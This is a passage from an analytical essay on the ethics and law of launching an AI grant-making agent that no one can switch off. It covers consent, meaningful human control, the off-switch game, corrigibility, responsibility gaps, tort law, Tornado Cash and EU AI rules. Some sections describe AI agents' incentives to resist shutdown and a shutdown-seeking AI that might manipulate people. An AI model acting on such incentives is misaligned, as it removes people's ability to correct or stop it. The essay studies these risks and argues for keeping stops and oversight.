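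According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, the wrong was a kind of domination, which means living at the mercy of someone else's unchecked power. A slave with a kind master is dominated even if the master never interferes with him, because the master could. Similarly, people can have a complaint about a risk that never harms them if someone else can impose it at will and with impunity. One remedy is to give the people at risk a role in the decision, but a vote by token holders gives that role to investors.

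Maheshwari and Nyholm don't require repeated use of power for domination, and the launcher used hers once, when she exposed the neighbors to years of risk without asking anyone. It is less clear whether the neighbors are still dominated after the launch. A defender of an unstoppable agent could argue that they aren't, because nobody then has power over what the agent does, and the neighbors depend on a program rather than on a person's will. That difference may not comfort them, since a person might at least respond to a plea.

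Maheshwari and Nyholm acknowledge that their account also seems to condemn driving and throwing a frisbee in a park. They answer that domination always counts against an activity, but that the activity's benefits can outweigh it. So domination alone doesn't show that the launch was wrong. But a token vote doesn't justify the launch unless the people at risk are among the voters.

### What people would have said

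The launcher might claim that her neighbors would have agreed to a community grant fund if she had asked. Hypothetical consent is most persuasive when asking is impossible, as with an unconscious patient who needs surgery, but the launcher could have asked some of her neighbors. She couldn't have asked a child who wasn't born yet, but it is also hard to say what that child would have agreed to.

Contract theorists sometimes ask what people would accept in an imagined fair discussion. Hansson objects that people deal with risk differently. One neighbor might care mostly about the worst that could happen, while another weighs each outcome by its probability and welcomes a grant fund that will probably do some good. If the theorist assumes they all use the same method, the method produces the agreement, and the imagined discussion adds nothing. Hansson doesn't think anyone has shown that people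 who use different methods would agree.

Scanlon's test avoids part of this problem because it depends on whether people would have good grounds to object, not on a prediction of what they would say. But for the same reason, passing the test doesn't give the launcher anyone's consent.

### Approval afterwards

The neighbors may come to accept the agent once they have seen its gardens. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents may restrict a child partly because they expect the child to see later that the parents were right. Chwang (2009) generalizes this idea in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, arguing that if consent before an act can make it permissible, consent afterwards can too.

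Chwang argues that consenting after the fact means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation or right to press charges. Gratitude isn't enough. Suppose a gang knocks a man out, so that he misses a plane that later explodes. He may be glad of it and still demand compensation, in which case he hasn't consented. In an example from Chwang's own experience, a graduate student cited a draft of his article and asked permission only afterwards. Chwang had no wish for the student to cite it, but he didn't mind, and said so.

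One objection to relying on later consent is that the person may die before giving it. Chwang replies that prior consent can also fail through bad luck, as when someone tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed. Bad luck undermines both kinds of consent if we judge acts by what actually happens, and neither if we judge them by what the person acting could reasonably expect. Chwang also considers a man who has sex with a woman against her will because he expects her not to mind later. He thinks that refusal carries special weight in sexual matters. It also protects a woman who agreed yesterday and refuses today, so he doesn't see the case as a problem for later consent in particular.

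Sun rejects this view with the case of a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose and tells the surgeon not to do any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does it anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. Sun thinks the surgeon still seriously wronged him. In another version, the patient wakes up upset, and his anger fades only after some years. On Chwang's view, the surgeon turns out to have done nothing wrong, which Sun finds implausible.

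Sun seems right about the nose, but Chwang could answer that the patient had clearly refused, and that refusals about one's own body might deserve the same special weight as refusals of sex. That would leave room for later consent from a neighbor who had said nothing about the agent beforehand.

Being nearly sure that each person will approve wouldn't help the launcher much, because she needs approval from many people. Suppose 200 people live near the agent's projects, and she is 99 percent sure that each one won't mind. If their reactions are independent, the chance that nobody minds is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. She should expect about two people to mind, probably the ones the agent has harmed. Neither the other 198 people nor the launcher can waive those two people's claims.

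### Being able to complain

People put up with many risks they never agreed to, and one explanation is that they can complain and get the activity stopped. A reckless driver can lose his license, and a city can close a factory that poisons its neighbors. In Chandler, the self-driving trial eventually ended. If this is what makes ordinary risks tolerable without consent, it can't justify the risks of an agent that no one can stop.

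The explanation needs some qualifying, because a pedestrian can't halt the car that is about to hit him, and Jeb can't ground an airline by himself. The important condition seems to be that somebody can stop the activity and has to listen to the people at risk. The issuer of the agent's dollar tokens could stop the agent, but it has no duty to answer a man with a flooded cellar, unless perhaps a court orders it to. An off switch wouldn't satisfy him if its owner ignored him. Some residents of Chandler still felt they had to throw rocks at the cars, even though they could see that the cars had operators.

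Stopping an activity also doesn't help its first victim, only the people it would have harmed later. If the neighbor could have the agent stopped after his cellar floods, the agent wouldn't pay the same volunteers to drain another lot in month 31.

### Books, discoveries and children

Nearly everyone accepts some other acts that can't be undone. An author can't take back a book once thousands of people have read it, and a scientist can't make the world forget a discovery. Either may do great harm to people who never agreed to its publication. Almost anything a person does may have large effects that she can neither foresee nor undo. *The paralysis argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill, 2021) contends that combining this fact with the usual moral rules against doing harm leads to the absurd conclusion that people should do as little as possible. So the fact that an act can't be undone isn't enough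 to make it wrong.

But a book makes no decisions after publication. If a reader uses it to hurt someone, the reader chose to do so, and other people can stop him and blame him. The cupcake machine is a bit like a book, because everything it will ever do is already fixed, but the grant-making agent keeps choosing whom to pay and which projects to support. And although publishing is normal, scientists don't assume it is harmless. Many would withhold a method for making a virus more dangerous, partly because they couldn't take it back.

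Having a child is a closer comparison. Parents create someone who will make decisions for decades, affecting strangers whom nobody consulted, and they can't undo it. Hardly anyone thinks they need the neighbors' permission. But the child can grow up to understand other people's complaints and answer for his actions, and if he won't stop hurting them, they can usually stop him. People can complain about the agent too, but it can't answer for what it does, and the launcher has tried to make sure that nobody can stop it.

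## Does human control require the power to stop?

An agent that nobody can stop seems almost by definition to be out of human control, though people may be able to exercise control in advance. A fighter pilot can't recall some missiles after firing them, yet few people would say the pilot had no control over where they went. Perhaps the launcher of the grant-making agent likewise exercised her control on the first day, when she chose its model, wrote its instructions and limited its money.

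### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, not computers, remain in control of important decisions and morally responsible for them. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on autonomous weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and warn that without a clear definition it could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase.

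Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a definition that also fits civilian machines such as self-driving cars. It has two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

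Neither condition mentions a way to stop the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted them from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person can control an action even if she could not have done anything else. In a standard example, a learner driver turns right. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have forced the car right if she had tried to turn left. She couldn't have gone left, but she still controlled the turn because she made it for her own reasons.

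A system that tracks reasons has to get things right in circumstances beyond those it actually encounters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that never confused wolves with huskies, but only because it detected the snow in the background of most of the wolf photos. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. By month 30, the grant-making agent may have a similar fault and still fund many good projects, but only because the people who plan them also tend to use the phrases it rewards.

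An agent can still track human reasons if it doesn't respond to its launcher's change of mind. A self-driving car should follow traffic law rather than its passenger's view of it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers or lawmakers rather than its user's. The agent may not have to respond to the launcher's wish to have her money back, but it surely should respond if it has become unfair to applicants. An agent that tracked reasons fully would change how it made grants, or stop making them, once people had strong enough reasons to want that. So an agent without an off switch could meet this condition in principle, but it would have to recognize its own faults so well that nobody ever needed to force it to stop. People must also be able to verify that it does this, and a few months of testing can't show how it will behave in year eight.

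Tracing can reach back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and then drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss a pilot whose collision-avoidance system prevents him from doing what he should. If he could have discovered this before takeoff and didn't check, he may be responsible for a collision he could no longer avoid. By the same reasoning, the launcher can't excuse herself in month 30 by saying she has no off switch, because she chose not to have one.

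The launcher may still fail the tracing condition if she didn't understand what she was launching. It also isn't enough for different people to meet different parts of the condition. The developer of the agent's open-weight model may know the model's weaknesses but feel no responsibility for a grant fund, while the launcher feels responsible but overestimates the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between a weapon's programmers and the commanders who use it, and conclude that nobody then meets the condition.

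They also write that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to take active steps to prevent bad outcomes. If those steps can all come before the launch, a launcher who tested her agent carefully might qualify. If someone must be able to take them while the agent is running, an agent that no one can stop or change fails the requirement. Their examples of the pilot and the drunk driver suggest that earlier steps can be enough. On their definition, an irrevocable launch can therefore be compatible with meaningful human control, provided that the agent's behavior never moves far from what its launcher understood.

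### A missile and a grant fund

Some people in the weapons debate think control always requires a way to stop. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control listed a means of rapidly aborting an attack among its minimum standards. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody has ever been able to stop a rock after throwing it, and that this standard would arguably outlaw whole classes of weapons going back to the sling. In their view, people who fire a missile they can't recall still have effective control over it if they know how it behaves in the conditions where they're using it, know its limits, and have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful.

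Two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on international law, define an autonomous weapon partly as one whose attack nobody can stop once it has begun. Their *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) emphasizes the decisions people make before deploying such a weapon. Their *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022) goes further, recommending an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons. At the fourth level of its five-level scale, the weapon chooses and attacks targets while a human supervises and can abort the attack, which leaves some meaningful human control. At the fifth level, nobody is involved after activation, and no meaningful human control remains.

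In *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini also want a human to act as a "fail-safe actor", although they reject a single standard for all weapons. This flexibility seems sensible because the need for the power to stop a system depends on how much can change after the last human decision.

A missile flies for a short time toward one target, so little can change while it is in the air, and its makers can test many identical copies. The grant-making agent, by contrast, makes decisions for years and reads text from strangers who are trying to influence it. A landmine is a closer comparison, since it may explode long after the person who laid it has left. Horowitz and Scharre mention limits on where and how long a weapon can operate as ways to keep it controllable, but only the agent's money limits how long it can run.

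So human control doesn't always require the power to stop. The owner of the cupcake machine controls it in advance about as well as a pilot controls a missile. But controlling an adaptive agent in the same way for ten years would require knowledge that nobody can have at launch.

### What a stop is worth

A simple model from AI research shows how much a person who launches an agent loses by giving up the power to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is meant to benefit a human but is uncertain whether a planned action would do so. The action is worth U to her, which may be negative, and switching the robot off is worth zero. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

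If she knows the sign of U and chooses rationally, she will let the robot act when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting for her decision is then never worse for her than acting at once, and it is strictly the best choice if U could be either positive or negative. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Her choice gives the robot information about U, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the familiar result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational person worse off on average. If the switch instead went off at random, waiting would have no such advantage.

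The same reasoning gives the value of a stop to someone who launches an agent. Let U now be the value of letting the agent run, compared with not running it. An irrevocable launch includes both the good outcomes and the bad ones, so on average it is worth

E[U].

If someone uses a stop perfectly, every negative outcome becomes zero, and the launch is worth

E[max(U, 0)].

The stop therefore adds

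E[max(U, 0)] − E[U] = E[max(−U, 0)],

which is the average harm that it prevents.

Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the agent is worth +10 and a 5 percent chance that it is worth −100 (these figures are invented). An irrevocable launch has an expected value of 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, and a launch with a perfect stop has an expected value of 9.5. Launching without the stop gives up more than half of that 9.5, which a launcher who looks only at the 4.5 may overlook.

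In the game, the human decides before the robot acts, but a person who launches an agent would usually notice harm only after some of it had happened. If a quarter of the harm comes before she stops the agent, stopping it adds 3.75 rather than 5.

She may also stop the agent when she shouldn't. Suppose that whoever holds the stop always stops a bad agent but wrongly stops a good one with probability *q*. The launch is then worth 9.5 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 4.5 only if

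*q* < 5 / 9.5 ≈ 53 percent.

The power to stop would be worth having even if its holder wrongly stopped half of all good agents. This estimate slightly understates its value, because it assumes that a good agent never runs again once stopped, though the holder could often restart it.

The limit is so generous because a bad agent is fairly likely in this example and does a great deal of harm. With a more reliable agent, the holder has to be more reliable too:

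| Chance that the agent is bad | Value of an irrevocable launch | Value with a perfect stop | The stop is worth having if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.89 | 9.99 | 1% |
| 1% | 8.9 | 9.9 | 10% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 53% |
| 10% | −1 | 9 | 100% |

In the last row, an irrevocable launch is worse than no launch, so a launch that can be stopped only has to be worth more than zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't have an off switch. If an autonomous car is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off button. The car's task is clear, and the toddler is a poor judge of how well the car is doing it. To rely on this example, a defender of an irrevocable launch would have to show that the agent is about as dependable as the car, and that everyone who might be given the power to stop it is about as poor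 a judge of its performance as the toddler is of the car's.

Adults probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this by letting the human allow the action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means worse judgment. With β = 10, the holder in the example wrongly stops a good agent 27 percent of the time, but leaves a bad one running less than once in 20,000 cases. The launch is then worth about 6.9, still well above 4.5.

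The game leaves out the best reason for giving up a stop, which is that some people won't deal with an agent while its launcher can switch it off. If their distrust lowers the value of a good agent from 10 to *g*, a launch with a perfect stop is worth 0.95 × *g*. This is less than the 4.5 from launching without a stop only if *g* is below about 4.7, so distrust would have to destroy about 53 percent of the agent's value before giving up the stop was the better choice. If the chance of a bad agent were 1 percent instead of 5 percent, a loss of about 10 percent would be enough. A launcher who relies on Schelling's argument therefore needs an agent that is very unlikely to go badly wrong, or applicants who are very suspicious of her.

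### Keeping options open

Economists reached a similar conclusion about wilderness in 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, writing separately, studied irreversible decisions. A landowner who leaves a forest alone can still build on it next year, but if she builds now, she can't get the forest back. If she may learn more about the forest's value in the meantime, waiting has extra value, even if she doesn't mind taking risks.

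Economists call this extra amount quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, and an irrevocable launch of the grant-making agent involves all three. A program as short as the cupcake machine leaves much less to learn, so the power to stop it would add little.

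The launcher could also wait a year and test the agent first. Suppose the tests detect a bad agent 60 percent of the time and never flag a good one. An irrevocable launch after the tests is worth 9.5 − 0.4 × 5 = 7.5. Waiting gains her 3, before subtracting what she loses by making no grants that year. No test could gain her more than 5, the value of perfect information. *Information and the concept of option value* shows more generally that the option value of waiting can't exceed the value of information when the choice is all or nothing. The paper is about land development, and some of its conclusions change if land can be developed a little at a time. The launcher could similarly start with $12,000 instead of $120,000.

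Testing before launch doesn't fully replace the power to stop an agent, because it finds only the faults that exist at the time. The agent in the earlier calculation about drift was harmless when it started, so a test on the first day would have found nothing wrong.

### A command that never arrives

A stop may not work if the agent resists it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have incentives by default to resist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent can therefore have a reason to resist without fearing death, because being shut down would prevent it from finishing its task.

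Soares and colleagues looked for a way to write an agent's goals so that it would shut down safely when someone pressed a button. They also wanted the agent to have no incentive to block the button or to get somebody to press it, and to pass the same behavior on to any systems it builds. None of the proposals they examined clearly met all these requirements.

The off-switch game suggests making the agent uncertain about what people want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that an overconfident agent has less reason to let people switch it off if it knows they make mistakes. But an agent that is too uncertain asks for approval so often that it is hardly useful.

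Corrigibility concerns how an agent responds to a command to stop, but the person who launched the grant-making agent has no reliable way to send one. She could write "please shut down" in its application form, but if the agent obeyed, any disappointed applicant could end the fund too. If it obeyed only messages it could verify as hers, she would have an off switch after all. Without one, even a fully cooperative agent would still be paying grants in month 31, because it would never receive a stop command it could trust.

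A designer could instead make stopping one of the agent's own goals, so that nobody has to send a command. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes systems whose ultimate goal is to be shut down. If such a system could escape human control and reach its own off button, it would press the button and do nothing worse. It might manipulate people into shutting it down. Soares and colleagues raised this problem, but Goldstein argues that it is not so serious.

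This control is set up before launch, and it could work for an agent that its launcher can't reach. But this tripwire reacts to dangerous abilities, and the grant-making agent can become unfair without gaining any. A compute network that automatically restarts failed jobs might also restart an agent that had shut itself down.

### Who holds the stop?

Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behavior. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon does what she wants, and she is clearly responsible, so both conditions hold. Similarly, a person with the power to stop an agent can use that power to do harm. A censor might stop the reading teacher that Fred Wilson imagined, and a thief who stole the launcher's off switch could threaten to use it unless paid.

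Suppose the holder stops a bad agent only with probability *d*. The launch is then worth

9.5 × (1 − *q*) − 5 × (1 − *d*),

and the stop is worth having only if *d* is more than 1.9 times *q*. A corrupt official who stops 60 percent of good agents and no bad ones would lower the value of the launch from 4.5 to −1.2. So it isn't true that any stop is better than none.

An honest person with the off switch can also fail to protect others. In the off-switch game, U is the value of the agent's action to the person with the switch. If the agent pays for gardens that the launcher loves but that flood the neighbors' cellars, the value may be positive for her and negative for them, so she may leave the agent running.

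But even if the launcher destroys the stop, the token issuer could still freeze the agent's money. A launcher who fears giving a stop to the wrong person may therefore leave one with people she didn't choose, who have promised nothing to her or to the applicants.

### A stop that nobody uses

Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the target. Someone who holds an off switch but never learns what the agent is doing has about as little control. The people at OpenAI were in this position while their test agents were inside Hugging Face's networks.

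Some systems also act too quickly for anyone to intervene. AIV and CAVV point out that people can't react in time to an incoming hypersonic missile. According to Horowitz and Scharre, at least 30 countries in 2015 had defensive weapons that could fire without a human approving each shot. People controlled these weapons by setting their rules, deciding when to activate them, and turning them off if the situation changed. A person who launched the grant-making agent and kept an off switch would have similar control over it. By the time she read about a bad grant, the payment would probably be final, but she could prevent the next one.

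By the formula above, a stop that nobody ever uses makes no difference, since both *q* and *d* are zero and the launch is still worth 4.5. But it does harm if people take greater risks because they rely on it. Suppose the launcher could choose a more ambitious agent, with an 85 percent chance of being worth +12 and a 15 percent chance of being worth −100. If she expects to use her stop perfectly, she will prefer this agent, because it seems to be worth 10.2, compared with 9.5 for the safer one. If she never uses the stop, the ambitious agent is worth −4.8. She would have been better off with no stop, because she would have chosen the safer agent.

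Someone therefore has to watch the agent and be ready to act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before deploying autonomous drones, including whether the general or the general's staff could deactivate a drone immediately. They doubt that commanders can properly assess everything on the list just because the rules require it. A person who launches a neighborhood grant fund has no staff, and she might put her off switch in a drawer and stop reading the agent's reports after a few months. Her neighbors would then be only slightly safer than after an irrevocable launch, though the man with the flooded cellar could still knock on her door and ask her to use the switch.

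## What does the law ask of someone who launches an unstoppable agent?

If the launcher can't switch off the grant-making agent, the man with the flooded cellar may look for someone to sue. He can't sue the agent because it isn't a legal person. The launcher may say that she didn't choose the garden, didn't know about it and couldn't have prevented it.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible for what some machines do. People usually hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough knowledge of what would happen and enough control over it. With an ordinary machine, somebody normally meets both conditions. If a factory robot crushes a box because of a design error, its maker is responsible, and if the operator ignored the manual, the operator is. But a machine that keeps learning after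 it leaves the factory may do things that neither of them could have predicted or prevented, and Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame them for those. He argued that society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

Hu and Rong distinguish four such gaps. There may be nobody with a guilty state of mind, nobody who can explain what the machine did, nobody in a position to take charge from now on, or nobody the law can make pay. One gap can exist without the others. A company may be unable to explain why its hiring program rejected someone, but a court can still order the company to pay compensation.

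Hu and Rong add that earlier writers assumed somebody could at least switch the machine off, which may not be true on decentralized infrastructure. The businesses that keep the agent running also each have a reasonable argument that they aren't responsible for it. A cable company, for example, carries data without reading it, and the owner of a rented machine can't see what runs inside its secure enclave. They compare this to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organization's decision that nobody seems to be at fault. An investigator in a large organization can at least follow the chain of command, but an agent's suppliers may not know of each other.

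From an earlier paper with Janna Tay, Hu and Rong take four "invalidities", or reasons why ordinary law works badly on such agents:

- Territorial: the agent runs on networks that cross borders, so no single country's law fully applies.
- Technical: the agent's infrastructure resists outside control by design.
- Enforcement: regulators may identify and punish the people who launched an agent but still be unable to stop it.
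- Accountability: the agent isn't a legal person, so it can't bear obligations.

The territorial problem seems smaller for the grant-making agent. If the launcher and the man with the cellar live in the same city, its courts can hear his claim against her wherever the agent's computers are. The enforcement problem arises even when regulators can find the launcher and punish her. In a case like this one, there may be plenty of people to blame, but no one who could obey an order to stop the agent.

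### What the launcher can answer for

Matthias's argument is most convincing for people surprised by what a machine does. The woman who launched the grant-making agent had less reason to be surprised, because she knowingly gave up the off switch. She is responsible for exposing her neighbors to an agent that she couldn't correct, though she may not be responsible for its choice of that particular lot. She may not be able to tell the man with the cellar why the agent picked the lot next to his house, but she can tell him that she can't stop it from paying for another garden because she gave up the off switch, whether or not he finds that answer acceptable.

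This reply depends on what she understood. Suppose a website lets anyone launch an agent with one click, with no notice that the launch is permanent. Someone who clicks has not knowingly given up control, and the website's builders may deserve more of the blame.

It also leaves a mismatch between the fault and the harm. Two people might launch identical agents, and only one agent might flood a cellar. Both people took the same risk, so it seems odd to blame one more than the other. Tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs, largely accepts this mismatch. A careless driver who hits a cyclist may owe a large sum, but would owe nothing for driving just as carelessly and hitting nobody.

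A launcher who took every reasonable precaution might still owe her neighbors something. Hu and Rong mention "moral entanglement", the philosopher Trystan Goetze's idea that people's connection to others can make them responsible for what those others do, even without day-to-day control. A parent whose child breaks a window usually apologizes and offers to pay, even if no parent could have prevented it. The launcher might likewise owe the man an apology and some help with pumping out his cellar. But he can't sue her for moral entanglement, so he needs a legal rule that she broke or one that makes her pay even if she did nothing wrong.

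### Negligence

Negligence is the most general such rule. The man would have to show that the launcher owed him a duty of care, that she was careless, and that her carelessness caused a kind of damage the law compensates.

As with the drunk driver, the careless act can come before the loss of control. In *People v. Decina* (1956), a New York driver had an epileptic seizure at the wheel and killed four children. He was unconscious when the car hit them, but New York's highest court allowed the prosecution to proceed because he knew he was prone to seizures and had chosen to drive alone. That was a criminal case, but the same reasoning applies to civil negligence. The person who launched the agent would not need to have foreseen exactly what it did. It is usually enough that a reasonable person would have foreseen the general kind of harm, and damage to the house next door is a fairly obvious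 risk of paying strangers to dig up empty lots.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed carelessness as a formula. A person is negligent if she omits a precaution and

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that, without a stop, there is a 20 percent chance of $30,000 in damage that a stop would have prevented (these figures are invented). The right-hand side is $6,000. If keeping a stop and watching the agent would have cost the launcher $2,500, leaving it out was negligent. If the chance of damage was 5 percent, the right-hand side is only $1,500 and it wasn't. Applicants' distrust of an agent that she could interfere with would count as part of B, so Schelling's argument for giving up the switch could help her in court. Judges rarely have such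 exact numbers, and many don't use the formula.

Causation is a bigger problem for the man with the cellar. An off switch would not have saved him, because the launcher would have had no reason to use it until his cellar flooded. He would have to find another fault, such as her failure to tell the agent to check a project's drainage. Someone whose cellar floods in month 31, after the launcher has learned of the danger, has a much better case that the lack of an off switch caused the damage. Either of them might find it easier to sue the volunteers who built the garden.

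Negligence law would do little for an applicant whom the agent unfairly rejected. It usually doesn't compensate people for purely financial losses, and nobody has a right to a grant. A law against discrimination might help if the agent favored one race or sex and the law covers private grants.

A successful claim is also worth only what the launcher can pay. If she has lost her job, the $60,000 left in the agent's wallet may be most of what she owns, and she can't get at it.

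### Explosives and escaped animals

Some rules impose strict liability, which means a person must pay for harm she causes even if she was careful. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. The House of Lords held that someone who brings onto his land something likely to cause harm if it escapes must pay for the damage when it does. English courts have since confined this rule to exceptionally dangerous things and unusual uses of land. American courts apply strict liability to uncommon activities, such as blasting, that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes care.

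Launching an unstoppable agent is uncommon, but a neighborhood grant fund is far less dangerous than dynamite, and the agent running it doesn't physically escape from anyone's land. The argument would be stronger for an agent that runs chemical equipment and weaker for one that breaks into computers, because these rules mainly cover physical harm.

The law on animals fits an irrevocable launch better in one respect. In English and American law, the keeper of a tiger is generally liable for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage, while the keeper of a dog is often liable only if he knew it was dangerous. Under the Animals Act 1971, a keeper in England and Wales who lets an animal go remains its keeper in law until somebody else takes over, even if the animal no longer belongs to anyone. Hu and Fangting's claim that nobody is responsible for feral animals is therefore too simple, at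 least for an animal that once had a keeper.

A similar rule for agents would prevent the launcher from escaping liability by throwing away the password. Courts don't apply animal law to software, so a legislature would have to write such a rule. It would also have to decide whether the launcher is liable for copies of the agent, since the last-keeper rule doesn't obviously cover an animal's offspring born in the wild.

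Without such a rule, giving up control can reduce a person's legal liability. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, a manufacturer can often avoid liability for a defect that probably arose after the sale, unless the defect comes from software updates, or a lack of them, within the manufacturer's control. A company that had made updates impossible might argue that they were outside its control, but it might not succeed, because courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. The directive wouldn't cover someone who launches a free grant fund, because they sell nothing.

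### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is the best-known legal test of code that nobody controls. It is a mixer, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where money came from. A user deposits a standard amount, such as 10 ether, into a pool with other people's deposits. Later she withdraws the same amount to a new address by proving that she made one of the deposits, without revealing which. People use it both for privacy and to launder stolen money. In 2020 its developers permanently removed anyone's ability to change or delete the central contracts, with more than a thousand volunteers taking part in the procedure.

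In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, which hacks for North Korea. The sanctions had practical effects even though nobody could switch the contracts off. Circle froze about $75,000 of its dollar tokens at the sanctioned addresses. For a time in late 2022, most new Ethereum blocks came through intermediaries that left out transactions with those addresses. Many of the people who assembled blocks were therefore discriminating between valid transactions, although Hu and Rong write that a blockchain can't do so. This slowed Tornado Cash's users but didn't lock them out, because other people still included their transactions.

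Six users sued, and in November 2024 they won in a federal appeals court. The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person or entity has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Fifth Circuit reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the unchangeable smart contracts, and North Korean hackers could still use them despite the sanctions. The judges also rejected the arguments that the code was a contract, because a contract needs at least two parties, or a service, because it was only a tool. They accepted that the government had good reason to worry about money laundering, but said Congress would have to update the law.

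The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, but the law may still reach unstoppable software. The Fifth Circuit interpreted only one statute and did not rule on smart contracts that someone can still change. Its reasoning also fits the grant-making agent badly, because even if nobody owned the agent's code, a government could still block the agent's money or forbid people to rent it a computer.

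The case against Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, continued. Prosecutors had charged him in 2023, alleging that he knowingly helped criminals hide more than $1 billion, as Protos reports in *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. The charges relied on what he and his partners did around the contracts, including running a website that people used to access them. On August 6, 2025, a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025).

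Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two charges. The judge has postponed it to April 26, 2027, because she has yet to rule on his request for an acquittal, The Block reported in *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). That ruling could also overturn his one conviction.

A Dutch court was less willing to excuse developers for code they no longer control. In May 2024 it sentenced Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He argued that he had no power to prevent criminals from using the software. The court answered that if he had wanted a way to act against abuse, he should have built one in. Pertsev appealed.

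The outcomes don't really conflict, because the American appeals court decided whether a government could put code on a sanctions list, while the criminal courts tried people. A launcher who walks away completely does less afterwards than Storm allegedly did, so a prosecutor would have to rely more on the launch and on what the launcher knew at the time. Funding gardens isn't a crime, so these cases pose little risk to a launcher whose agent does that, but someone who launched an agent knowing that thieves would use it might be in serious legal danger.

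### Laws that require a stop

A legal duty to keep a way to stop an agent is useful only if it applies before launch. Once an unstoppable agent is running, a judge can fine the launcher for not having an off switch but can't make her stop the agent.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it, before anyone uses it, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the design must let those people interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Once the system is in use, Article 26 requires the people using it to suspend its use if they have reason to think that it poses a serious risk. They can't do this if the maker left out a way to stop it.

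"High-risk" covers AI in certain regulated products and in listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. A private fund for neighborhood projects probably isn't on the list, but an unstoppable agent that screened job applicants would be. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

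Article 36 of the EU's Data Act comes closer to the technology but covers even fewer launches. It requires a smart contract to include a way to stop or interrupt it safely, but only if the contract carries out an agreement to share data. The duty falls on whoever sells the application that uses the contract or, if there is no seller, on whoever deploys the contract for others as part of their business. Neither the cupcake machine nor the grant-making agent carries out an agreement to share data, so the article doesn't apply to them.

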